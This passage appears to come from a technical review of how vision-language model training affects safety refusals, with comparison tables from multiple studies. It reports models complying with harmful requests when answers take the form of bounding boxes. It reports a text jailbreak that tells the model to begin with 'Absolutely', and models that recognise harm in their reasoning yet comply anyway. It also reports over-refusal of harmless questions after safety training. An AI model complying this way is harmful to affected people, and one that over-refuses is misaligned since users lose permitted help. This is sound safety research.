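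The scoring probably understates the gap. A judge model counted an empty answer, or a box around a clearly irrelevant object, as a refusal. Some of the grounding "refusals" may therefore have been failures to find the target.

Shayegani and colleagues suspected that safety training had taught the models to refuse in prose, while grounding training had taught them to produce coordinates. To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on different data mixtures. The full mixture contained refusals of both kinds of request, along with harmless grounding tasks. Another mixture left out all the safety examples in grounding form.

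| Harmful requests refused by Qwen3-VL-8B | VLSU | BBQ-V | Asimov-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer, before fine-tuning | 78.0% | 88.8% | 45.7% |
| Grounding, before fine-tuning | 9.7% | 15.0% | 4.9% |
| Grounding, after training on written refusals only | 1.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Grounding, after training on the full mixture | 96.5% | 92.8% | 68.9% |

Training on written refusals raised written refusal on VLSU from 78.0% to 86.5%, but grounding refusal fell. The training data still included ordinary grounding tasks, which always end in coordinates, and this may be why the model became even more compliant with grounding requests. Training on refusals in grounding form only improved both kinds of refusal. The two versions also differed in size, with 20 written refusals in one and 100 grounding refusals in the other, but those 20 were enough to change the model's written answers.

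The full mixture barely changed accuracy on a pointing test, which went from 65.5% to 65.4%. On a separate test, refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests rose from 15.3% to 24.7%.

None of this research tested a chat model with its original weights, but it has a fairly direct implication for freezing. Freezing preserves what a text-only chat model learned about refusing, which it learned from written answers. If a builder then trains a projector or adapter so that the model can output boxes, the earlier refusal training may not cover them. The usual text-only safety tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model's written refusals would be intact.

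The repair also relied on training the language model, which a frozen backbone rules out. Shayegani and colleagues trained only that part and froze the vision encoder and projector. Whether training the projector alone could achieve the same is an open question. Written safety instructions helped only partly. A general instruction to refuse unethical requests raised Qwen3-VL's grounding refusal rate on VLSU from 9.7% to 31.0%. Also offering it dummy coordinates to use when refusing raised the rate to 39.5%, but the model then declined to answer 43.7% of the harmless written questions in the same collection, up from none. A projector trained on refusals might do better than a written prompt because it can adjust its output to each image.

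The models may recognize the harm and still comply. VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before it answers. On BBQ-V, that reasoning supported refusing 64.5% of the grounding requests, yet the model marked a target in over 99% of its answers. At one of its upper layers, the internal vectors for harmful grounding requests lay close to those for harmless text, while the vectors for the matching written requests extended further toward the region associated with refusal. Fine-tuning moved the vectors for harmful grounding requests toward that region and left those for harmless ones mostly where they were.

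In ordinary conversation, a mask reader such as F-LMM's marks objects that the language model has named, so a written refusal leaves it little to mark. But for the tests in which a user describes an object, Wu and colleagues prepared the training data by inserting the description into the model's side of the conversation, as if the model had written it. A product built this way could draw a mask for a harmful description without the language model having a chance to refuse.

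### Following instructions about an image

Grounding requires a form of answer that is new to a frozen chat model, but the model can also have trouble with ordinary written answers about images. After LLaVA's first training stage, for example, a system may describe a picture when the user asks how many people are in it. The language model can still follow instructions, but training on captions has produced visual tokens that make it more likely to describe the image.

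This explains why seven minutes of extra training on one linear layer could fix MiniGPT-4's rambling answers. Vicuna could already write coherent answers, so the training only had to keep the layer's output from disrupting them. But all the examples in that round asked for descriptions, which are a narrow kind of task.

InstructBLIP builds on BLIP-2, which had learned from captions, by training it on a wider range of instructions. Dai and colleagues argue that captions alone are too limited for tasks that require more than description, so they trained BLIP-2's Q-Former on many kinds of visual task, with 10 to 15 differently worded instructions for most datasets. Where a dataset's answers were short, some of the instructions asked for a short answer, so that the system would not learn to always be brief. The language models stayed frozen, so differences from BLIP-2 come from training outside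 the backbone.

| Test | BLIP-2, Vicuna-7B | InstructBLIP, Vicuna-7B | BLIP-2, FlanT5-XL | InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (questions about scenes) | 38.6 | 49.2 | 44.0 | 48.4 |
| VizWiz (photos taken by blind people) | 25.3 | 34.5 | 29.8 | 32.7 |
| iVQA (questions about videos) | 27.5 | 52.2 | 40.4 | 53.1 |
| ScienceQA (with images) | 53.8 | 60.5 | 54.9 | 70.4 |
| Visual Dialog | 44.9 | 45.2 | 45.7 | 46.6 |

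These tests used datasets that InstructBLIP had not trained on. On iVQA, BLIP-2 with Vicuna was 13 points behind BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XL, a smaller language model, but only 1 point behind after instruction training. Most of that gap therefore came from how the Q-Former passed visual information to the language model rather than from Vicuna's limitations.

Some of the improvement was in the form of the answers. In GQA, VizWiz and iVQA, the system writes its own answer, and a correct answer in the wrong form scores nothing. ScienceQA and Visual Dialog were scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the listed options, so form mattered less. Visual Dialog hardly improved, but ScienceQA rose by 7 and 16 points, which suggests that InstructBLIP also got more useful information from the images.

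To measure how much of this gain came from giving the Q-Former the instruction, Dai and colleagues trained a version of the FlanT5-XL system in which only the language model received it. The ScienceQA score fell from 70.4 to 63.4 and the GQA score from 48.4 to 45.9, but both were still higher than BLIP-2's. So on ScienceQA, a little over half of the total gain came from the instruction data and the rest from conditioning the visual tokens on the instruction.

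All five tests reward short answers, which favors InstructBLIP. In Zong and colleagues' comparisons with GPT-4V, it did much worse than LLaVA-1.5 in open-ended conversation about images. A frozen backbone can follow instructions about images, but the trained parts seem to determine how it answers, including how much it writes.

### Written instructions after full training

Without an image, a frozen backbone follows instructions exactly as well as the original chat model. Full fine-tuning can weaken that ability. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with text classification tasks whose instructions specify the word to use for each answer. For a favorable movie review, the required word might be "positive", a meaningless label such as "foo", or "negative". The last version tests whether a model follows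 the instruction when it conflicts with the usual label.

One study applied the LLaVA-1.5 design to Llama 2's chat model and to the newer Llama 3.1, training both the projector and the language model. After training on LLaVA's own instruction data, which contains no explicit instructions about answer format, the models became much worse at following such instructions.

They then made two training sets from the same 5,000 photographs, only one of which included instructions about the form of the answer, such as writing only in lowercase. Models trained with those instructions tended to follow the test instructions more accurately. They repeated the experiment with captions in place of the photographs. With Llama 2, scores fell after every kind of training except text-only training that included instructions about form. Because text-only training without those instructions also lowered scores,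 images are not the only cause of the decline.

The scoring also penalizes wordiness. If the required answer is "positive" and the model writes "the movie review is positive", it gets 0.4 out of 1. Some of the decline may therefore come from models that chose the right label but added other words. That still breaks the instruction, though it's a milder failure than choosing the wrong label.

### Does full training weaken general language ability?

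Published results on this question seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues, who tested LLaVA with blank images, cite an earlier finding that LLaVA scored lower on MT-Bench than both Vicuna-13B, the chat model it was built on, and the smaller Vicuna-7B. Zong and colleagues found that "language helpfulness" dropped from 55.5 to 49.0 when Vicuna-7B became LLaVA-1.5. But in 2024 experiments with Llama 2's chat model, Lee and colleagues found the same average before and after visual training.

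| Measure | Chat model | Before | After visual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | Vicuna-13B | 6.57 | 5.92 |
| MMLU | Vicuna-7B | 48.6% | 36.5% |
| AlpacaEval | Vicuna-7B | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| MMLU | Vicuna-13B | 54.5% | 44.7% |
| AlpacaEval | Vicuna-13B | 63.2% | 63.3% |
| MMLU | Llama-2-Chat 7B (MiniGPT-v2, LoRA) | 45.3% | 41.4% |
| AlpacaEval | Llama-2-Chat 7B (MiniGPT-v2, LoRA) | 37.0% | 38.7% |
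| Average of seven tests | Llama-2-Chat 7B (LLaVA recipe) | 51.4% | 51.4% |

The figure from Zong and colleagues is the average of scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares open-ended answers with reference answers. Nearly all of the decline was on MMLU. Guessing scores 25% on that test, so the smaller LLaVA lost about half of its base model's lead over guessing. Its open-ended answers were almost as good as the base model's.

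Lee and colleagues used neither test. Their seven tests cover general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, logical puzzles and languages other than English, and none measures the quality of long answers. The average was stable, but individual scores changed slightly in both directions. Scores on trivia questions rose from 55.7% to 58.6%, while scores on school mathematics fell from 17.8% to 16.3% and those on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 42.6% to 40.6%.

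The starting model may account for some of the disagreement. Llama 2's chat model lost only 4 points on MMLU when it became MiniGPT-v2, compared with 10 to 12 points for the Vicuna models. MiniGPT-v2 also used LoRA and different data, so the starting model isn't the only difference, but Vicuna-7B's MMLU score still fell to 37.5% with LoRA.

The drop on MT-Bench is harder to reconcile with the steady AlpacaEval scores, because both tests use a judge model to rate open-ended answers. MT-Bench also asks follow-up questions and includes mathematics and programming, which may be where LLaVA got worse. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) offers some support for this, reporting that LLaVA models built on Vicuna roughly matched or beat Vicuna on most text reasoning tasks, but not on school mathematics.

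The same paper found a broader loss with a stronger starting model. A LLaVA-1.6 model built on Mistral was worse than Mistral on every task except one about common sense. The researchers suggest that better language models have more ability to lose. Two starting models are too few to establish that, but the explanation would make sense if visual instruction data teaches a model to write worse answers than it otherwise would.

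Experiments with rewritten data support this explanation. *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025) reports that rewriting training examples in the style of the language model that learns from them improved MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores for all the models tested. It also raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA's score on LLaVA-in-the-Wild from 63.4 to 67.5. Examples rewritten in another model's style raised it only to 63.8, so cleaner writing alone doesn't explain the benefit. According to *IAA*, a related cause is that many visual training examples have short texts, which make a fully trained model's answers less complete.

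Results for newer models vary just as widely. Llama 3.1's answers collapsed in the 3D experiments by Iskandar and colleagues, while NVLM's text scores rose. The loss seems to depend mainly on the training data and settings, so a builder who trains the language model has to retest its written abilities after each change to either.

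## Can partly trained designs keep both refusal and visual ability?

Some designs train more than a projector but preserve the original language model by adding weights that are used only when an image is present. These designs can keep text-only refusal intact and come close to full training on visual tests, but they don't ensure refusal once an image is attached. In published tests, the systems that most reliably refuse requests with images have usually been trained to do so, and builders can add the same refusal training to a fully trained model.

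### Freezing some of the layers

The simplest compromise is to train the language model but leave some of its layers fixed. Lee and colleagues tried this in 2024 with three blocks of Llama-2-Chat's 32 layers, training the model with the LLaVA recipe. They measured visual accuracy as the average score on three multiple-choice tests.

| Frozen layers | Visual accuracy | Harmless XSTest questions refused | Unsafe answers, text only | Unsafe answers, with images |
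|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64.3% | 25.1% | 58.6% | 97.3% |
| 0–5 | 65.1% | 21.3% | 65.3% | 98.4% |
| 6–14 | 65.2% | 27.4% | 41.3% | 91.5% |
| 15–31 | 48.3% | 26.1% | 61.6% | 97.9% |

Freezing layers 6 to 14, the suspected safety layers, prevented about a third of the loss of text-only refusal. The original chat model gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of text-only requests. Full training raised that rate by 48 points, and freezing these layers reduced the increase by 17 points without lowering visual accuracy. The paper's main results instead give the fully trained model's rate as 54.4%; if that figure is correct, the reduction was 13 points. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Vicuna, freezing the same layers lowered the rate of unsafe answers to text-only requests by 11 points, from 58.7% to 47.6%, and lowered visual accuracy by about one point.

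Freezing more layers did not preserve more refusal. Freezing layers 15 to 31, over half of the model, didn't help refusal and lowered visual accuracy by 16 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the model could no longer learn high-level visual concepts. They did not freeze any other block of nine layers, so it is unclear how much the choice of layers 6 to 14 mattered.

Freezing a block of layers can't guarantee the model's original behavior, even for text, because layers 0 to 5 now send the block different vectors and layers 15 to 31 process its output differently. A builder who freezes some layers therefore has to retest text-only refusal, as after full training. With images, the model still gave unsafe answers to more than nine in ten requests.

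### Separate weights for image positions

A more precise method is to give images their own weights. In *CogVLM*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023) copied the attention and feed-forward matrices in every layer of Vicuna-7B and called the copies a visual expert. Training can change these copies, which process image positions, while text positions still pass through the original, frozen matrices.

The two kinds of position still meet in the attention layers. Leaving out some details, a text position receives

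output = Σ aⱼ · V_text xⱼ + Σ aᵢ · V_image xᵢ

The first sum runs over the text positions and the second over the image positions. Each x is the vector at a position, each a is the share of attention that position receives, V_text is the original value matrix and V_image is the trained copy. If there is no image, the second sum disappears, the text receives all the attention, and the whole network computes exactly what the original model, Vicuna, would.

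When the input includes an image, the text positions still use their original weights, but in every layer they take in information produced by trained weights. In this way the visual expert resembles full prefix-tuning more than an ordinary projector. It has more ways than a projector to improve the model's use of an image, but also to push the model toward complying.

Wang and colleagues compared this design with training only the projector and with training the whole language model, using the same number of training steps for each.

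| Trained parts | Trained parameters | VQAv2 (everyday photographs) | OKVQA (outside knowledge) | TextVQA (text in photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| projector | 0.14B | 73.8 | 55.1 | 40.7 |
| projector and language model | 6.9B | 78.9 | 56.8 | 44.7 |
| projector and visual expert in every fourth layer | 1.7B | 77.6 | 58.9 | 44.1 |
| projector and visual expert in every layer | 6.6B | 80.0 | 59.3 | 45.3 |

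The full visual expert beat the trained language model on all three tests and on two captioning tests. The largest difference in the table was on questions that need outside knowledge. Training the language model on captions may have made it forget facts, which would explain this difference. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues found that such training lowered the model's MMLU score to 24.9% after 2,500 steps, which is no better than guessing.

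These results help explain why a projector alone is often not enough. The language model apparently needs to process image positions differently, but it can process text positions as before. Placing a visual expert in every fourth layer, rather than every layer, provided most of the improvement with about a quarter of the added weights.

The design can also produce coordinates. Wang and colleagues trained their model on data that included 40 million images with bounding boxes, and its grounding version scored 92.8 on a RefCOCO test of placing boxes around described objects. Qwen-VL, whose developers had trained its language model, scored 89.4. Separate image weights and enough examples seem to let a chat model turn visual tokens into coordinates, which text training alone doesn't teach it to do.

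The main drawback of the visual expert is that it nearly doubles the number of weights to store, although the amount of calculation per position stays about the same. Wang and colleagues also trained CogVLM on about 1.5 billion image–text pairs, over 2,000 times as many as in LLaVA-1.5's first stage, so CogVLM's higher scores in published rankings aren't due to its design alone.

### Does CogVLM refuse requests with images?

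Wang and colleagues report no refusal results for CogVLM in their main evaluation, but Zong and colleagues tested it on VLGuard. CogVLM answered 68.5% of harmful written instructions paired with a harmless image, while the fully fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, built on the same version of Vicuna-7B, answered 87.5%. With harmful images, CogVLM answered 74.4% of instructions and LLaVA-1.5 answered 72.6%.

This comparison is more informative than the one with InstructBLIP. CogVLM and LLaVA share a language model, and their answers to harmless instructions were about equally helpful, so poor instruction following is unlikely to explain the difference. CogVLM also did better when the harmful content was in the words but no better when it was in the picture, which is what one would expect from intact text weights.

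But the two systems differ in their training data and vision encoders, and the evaluation used keyword matching to identify answers. InternLM-XComposer, whose developers had trained the language model with LoRA, answered only 61.8% of harmful instructions with harmless images and 44.8% with harmful ones. It started from a different language model, so this doesn't show that LoRA is safer. It does show that a system can have a lower answer rate without fixed text weights, and that fixing them doesn't guarantee a low rate.

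CogVLM2 may not keep CogVLM's text-only guarantee. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept the visual expert in *CogVLM2* but replaced Vicuna with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They describe the design as preserving language ability, but also say they fine-tuned all parameters during visual instruction training. If that includes the original text matrices, CogVLM2's answers to text-only requests could differ from Llama 3's. They report no refusal tests that would show whether refusals changed.

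Hong and colleagues also built GLM-4V-9B, which has no visual expert. They trained all its weights on a mixture of text and images, and noticed that language and image understanding competed and that performance on language tasks fell slightly. CogVLM2 scored higher on scanned documents (92.3 against 81.0) and charts (81.0 against 71.1), while GLM-4V did better on science diagrams (81.1 against 73.4). These differences may not be due to the visual expert, because the systems also use different language models, and only GLM-4V had trained on the dataset used for the diagram test.

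### A LoRA update that switches on with an image

Microsoft added far fewer weights to build Phi-4-multimodal. According to *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), the company froze Phi-4-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter chat model that had already gone through safety training, and trained a LoRA update for images. The update has 370 million parameters, and the vision encoder and projector have another 440 million. A separate LoRA update handles speech.

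For text alone, the system uses a layer's original matrix W, and for a request with an image it uses W + BA. It can switch the update BA off because B and A remain separate from W. Merging the update into W permanently, as Iskandar and colleagues did before retesting their models on text, would remove this option.

The developers trained the visual parts in four stages:

1. They trained the projector on captions.
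2. They trained the projector and vision encoder on a large collection of images, documents and charts.
3. They added the LoRA update and trained it with the encoder and projector on visual instructions.
4. They froze the encoder and continued with examples that contained several images or video frames.

Phi-4-multimodal kept the original weights of its language model, Phi-4-Mini, frozen throughout training. The developers report an average of 72.0 on 15 visual tests, compared with 68.7 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 73.3 for the 7-billion-parameter version. On BLINK, which includes tasks that compare images, Phi-4-multimodal scored 61.3 and the larger Qwen model scored 55.3. A design that keeps the original weights can therefore handle several images if it adds trainable weights inside the language model and is trained on suitable data. But the developers did not train a second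 version with all of Phi-4-Mini's weights unfrozen, so these scores don't measure how much visual ability their design loses.

The Phi-4-Mini Technical Report also states that text-only performance is unchanged, but its safety results don't quite match this claim. With the same weights and input, Phi-4-Mini and Phi-4-multimodal should behave identically, apart from random variation.

| Text-only test | Phi-4-Mini | Phi-4-multimodal |
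|---|---|---|
| Harmful XSTest questions refused | 93.5% | 92.0% |
| Harmless XSTest questions refused | 20.8% | 26.4% |
| Harmful content in answers, English | 3.75% | 4.0% |
| Harmful content in answers, with jailbreaks | 1.25% | 2.25% |
| Harmful content in answers, average of eight languages | 3.91% | 5.06% |

The gap on harmless XSTest questions is 14 of 250 prompts. In the tests for harmful content, GPT-4o played the user, so the conversations varied. But Phi-4-multimodal produced harmful content more often in all eight languages, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The two models may have had different system prompts, or the released Phi-4-Mini may differ slightly from the version inside Phi-4-multimodal. The developers give no explanation. Comparing next-token probabilities on the same prompts would show whether the text path is unchanged.

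The original weights no longer protect refusal once a user attaches an image. The developers added LoRA to every linear layer of the language model, so the words of the request presumably pass through altered layers too, whereas in CogVLM they still pass through the original matrices. In LLaVA, LoRA weakened refusal more than full fine-tuning did, so it is not a safer kind of change.

Microsoft therefore included safety examples in the visual training. Phi-4-multimodal scored 8.91 out of 10 for safety on VLGuard, about the same as GPT-4V's 8.90, while an older LLaVA-1.6 model scored 5.62. On a second public test it scored 6.39, against 6.81 for GPT-4V and 3.86 for LLaVA-1.6. These are judge scores, so they can't be converted into unsafe-answer rates. There is also no version trained without the safety examples, so it's unclear how much they contributed. For speech, Microsoft converted its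 text safety data into audio instead of relying on the frozen model's written refusals.

### A separate safety projector

Another approach leaves the visual system in place and adds parts that look for danger. Liu, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models*, added three parts to LLaVA-1.5 and named the result SafeVLM:

- A safety projector converts the image features into extra visual tokens that carry information about risk.
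- Safety tokens are learned vectors that the system adds to the visual tokens.
- A safety head classifies the request by type of risk, such as privacy or politics, and by one of four levels, from safe to answer to reject.

They first froze the existing vision-language model and trained only the newly added parts on about 14,000 examples. Then they froze those parts and trained the language model on about 100,000 examples, most of them harmless. The safety head's output determines which safety instructions the language model receives. A builder can therefore set different rules for adults and children without retraining the model.

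SafeVLM scored 8.26 out of 10 on a general safety test, up from 6.39 for LLaVA-1.5. It scored slightly higher on two common visual tests and slightly lower on a third. On XSTest, unsafe answers dropped from 26.5% to 7.0%, but refusals of harmless questions rose from 8.8% to 21.9%. SafeVLM was still easy to jailbreak with text. When told to begin with "Absolutely", it answered 69.9% of harmful commands, compared with 78.3% for LLaVA.

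For some risks, most of the improvement came from the safety head, a classifier that recognizes the image and passes the result to the language model as text. With neither the safety head nor the safety tokens, the system scored 1.5 out of 10 on pornographic images. Adding the tokens raised the score only to 1.6, while adding the head raised it to 7.6.

It is less clear what SafeVLM can do with frozen language weights. Liu and colleagues report versions with and without LoRA, and say that the version without it does not unfreeze the language model. Yet that version's unsafe-answer rate on XSTest, which contains no images, fell from 26.5% to 7.5%. A frozen model given the same text would have stayed at 26.5%, so either training changed the language weights or the system added safety tokens or instructions to text-only requests.

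In principle, a builder could use a similar classifier with an untouched chat model. Like the modality-gap penalty and the correction to internal vectors, it would leave the backbone's weights unchanged. But SafeVLM doesn't test this combination, because it uses LLaVA-1.5, whose backbone had already gone through full visual training.

### Training everything and then restoring refusal

The main alternative to these designs is to train the whole language model and teach it to refuse again. Zong and colleagues built a training set of about 3,000 examples from 2,000 images, separate from the VLGuard test images. The examples include refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. They either mixed this set into LLaVA-1.5's usual visual instructions, where it made up about 0.3% of the data, or used it for a short round of training afterwards.

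Mixing the VLGuard safety data into fine-tuning reduced how often the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA answered harmful written instructions paired with harmless images, from 87.5% to 0.9%. With harmful images, the rate fell from 72.6% to 0.9%. Scores on ScienceQA and VizWiz, which test visual ability, both rose slightly.

Text-only refusal also improved, possibly beyond what freezing would have preserved. By keyword matching, the retrained LLaVA did better than the original Vicuna on both kinds of XSTest question. It answered 4.0% of the harmful ones, compared with 9.5% for Vicuna, and refused 17.6% of the harmless ones, compared with 26.0%. But Llama-Guard rated 8.0% of the retrained model's answers to harmful questions unsafe, compared with 1.5% of Vicuna's. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the retrained model again did better by keyword matching, while Llama-Guard rated 1.0% of each model's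 answers unsafe. So at least for the smaller model, whether safety data can fully replace a frozen backbone for text depends on how the answers are judged.

Safety data doesn't bring back everything else that training changed. The retrained 7-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 37.7% on MMLU, about 11 points below Vicuna.

The safety examples have to include images. When Zong and colleagues used text-only safety data, LLaVA refused almost all harmful commands given without an image, but it still answered 85.1% of harmful written instructions accompanied by a harmless image, barely less than before. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained another Llama 2 model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones. Text-only preference data lowered its unsafe-answer rate with images from 95.4% to 90.8%, while preference data with images lowered it to 14.0%. These models' backbones had all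 gone through visual training, but the results suggest why a frozen chat model, which learned to refuse only from text, may fail to refuse when an image is present.

Near-zero rates of unsafe answers on VLGuard probably overstate the protection, because its training and test images come from the same collections. Lee and colleagues mixed the VLGuard training set into Llama-2-Chat's visual instructions and tested the model on other benchmarks. Unsafe answers to prompts with images fell from 96.2% to 3.1% on average. But the rate was 39.5% on SIUO, a small test in which the text and image each look harmless but together call for an unsafe answer.

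The same training improved text-only refusal much less, lowering the unsafe-answer rate from 54.4% to 44.8%. On the plainer requests in SorryBench, the rate fell from 26.2% to 15.8%, still more than twice the original chat model's 6.5%.

### Safety training and over-refusal

Lee and colleagues cut the unsafe-answer rate to 0.7%, both with and without images, by training on VLGuard after the visual instructions instead of mixing the two. The model then refused 73.2% of harmless XSTest questions, up from 19.6% after visual training but only slightly more than the 68.0% they measured for the original Llama-2-Chat. By this measure, a frozen backbone would have been almost as overcautious. The side effect was much clearer with Vicuna, where over-refusal rose from 27.3% in the original chat model to 92.8%.

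The reported damage to visual ability is partly misleading. Average accuracy in the Llama experiment fell from 64.3% to 42.3%, but almost all of the drop came from one test, MME, which fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Guessing would get about half of MME's two-answer questions right, so the model had evidently stopped giving answers the scoring program could use, perhaps because it was refusing. On the other two tests, accuracy fell by only 5.2 and 2.8 points.

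A builder can avoid much of the over-refusal by adding ordinary examples to the safety training. Zong and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Training after the visual instructions | Harmful XSTest questions answered | Harmless XSTest questions refused | Harmful instructions answered, harmless image |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 26.5% | 8.8% | 87.5% |
| VLGuard only | 0.0% | 58.4% | 0.5% |
| VLGuard and 5,000 LLaVA examples | 6.0% | 19.2% | 0.9% |
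| VLGuard and 5,000 text-only examples | 8.5% | 18.9% | 1.2% |

Unlike the safety examples, the extra examples could be text alone. Adding them somewhat increased unsafe answers to written questions but hardly affected refusal when prompts included images.

Shayegani and colleagues' 2026 experiments with boxes and points suggest that such mixtures still work on newer models, again with some increase in over-refusal.

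### Merging a safe model with a capable one

Instead of looking for the right mixture of data, Lee and colleagues averaged the weights of two finished models. One was the overcautious model from their sequential safety training. The other had received extra training on conversations about images and had strong visual ability but little refusal. Each weight in the merged model was

θ = α · θ_safe + (1 − α) · θ_capable

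With α = 0.4, a weight that is 0.10 in the safe model and 0.20 in the capable one becomes 0.16 in the merged model. The merged model gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of text-only requests and 0.7% of requests with images, and its visual accuracy was 61.6%. It was about as safe as the safe model and had most of the capable model's visual ability.

Both models started from the same visually trained Llama-2-Chat, which may be why averaging worked. Gröger and colleagues similarly found they could blend projectors only if both started from the same weights.

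Lee and colleagues chose the value of α that did best on the benchmarks they report, so the result looks somewhat better than it would on new tests. Their selection score also ignored over-refusal, and they don't report the merged Llama model's XSTest result. In the Vicuna version, merging removed most of the over-refusal. The merged model refused 31.1% of harmless questions, compared with 92.8% for the safe model and 27.3% for the original Vicuna. But its visual accuracy was only 49.4%, well below the capable model's 61.9%.

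### The designs compared

Lee and colleagues tested all the Llama-2-Chat systems in the table below in the same way, so those rows are comparable. Other comparisons are only rough because the requests and judges differ. The Vicuna and LLaVA results and CogVLM's result with images come from Zong and colleagues, and the remaining figures come from the systems' developers. For systems outside the Llama-2-Chat group, the text-only column gives the share of harmful XSTest questions that the model did not refuse. An empty cell means these sources give no result.

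| Design | Unsafe answers, text only | Refusal with images | Harmless XSTest questions refused | Visual ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, original chat model | 10.4% | | 68.0% | |
| Llama-2-Chat, full training | 54.4% | 96.2% unsafe | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama-2-Chat, layers 6–14 frozen | 41.3% | 91.5% unsafe | 27.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama-2-Chat, safety data mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% unsafe | 21.2% | 64.1% |
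| Llama-2-Chat, safety training afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% unsafe | 73.2% | 42.3% |
| Llama-2-Chat, merged weights | 0.3% | 0.7% unsafe | | 61.6% |
| Vicuna-7B, original chat model | 9.5% | | 26.0% | |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, full training | 26.5% | 87.5% unsafe (VLGuard, harmless images) | 8.8% | ScienceQA 67.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, safety data mixed in | 4.0% | 0.9% unsafe (VLGuard, harmless images) | 17.6% | ScienceQA 68.5 |
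| CogVLM, visual expert | | 68.5% unsafe (VLGuard, harmless images) | | MMBench 77.6 |
| CogVLM2, visual expert | | | | MMBench 80.5 |
| Phi-4-multimodal, switchable LoRA | 8.0% | safety score 8.91 of 10 (VLGuard) | 26.4% | MMBench 86.7 |
| SafeVLM with LoRA | 7.0% | safety score 8.26 of 10 (RTVLM) | 21.9% | MMBench 68.5 |
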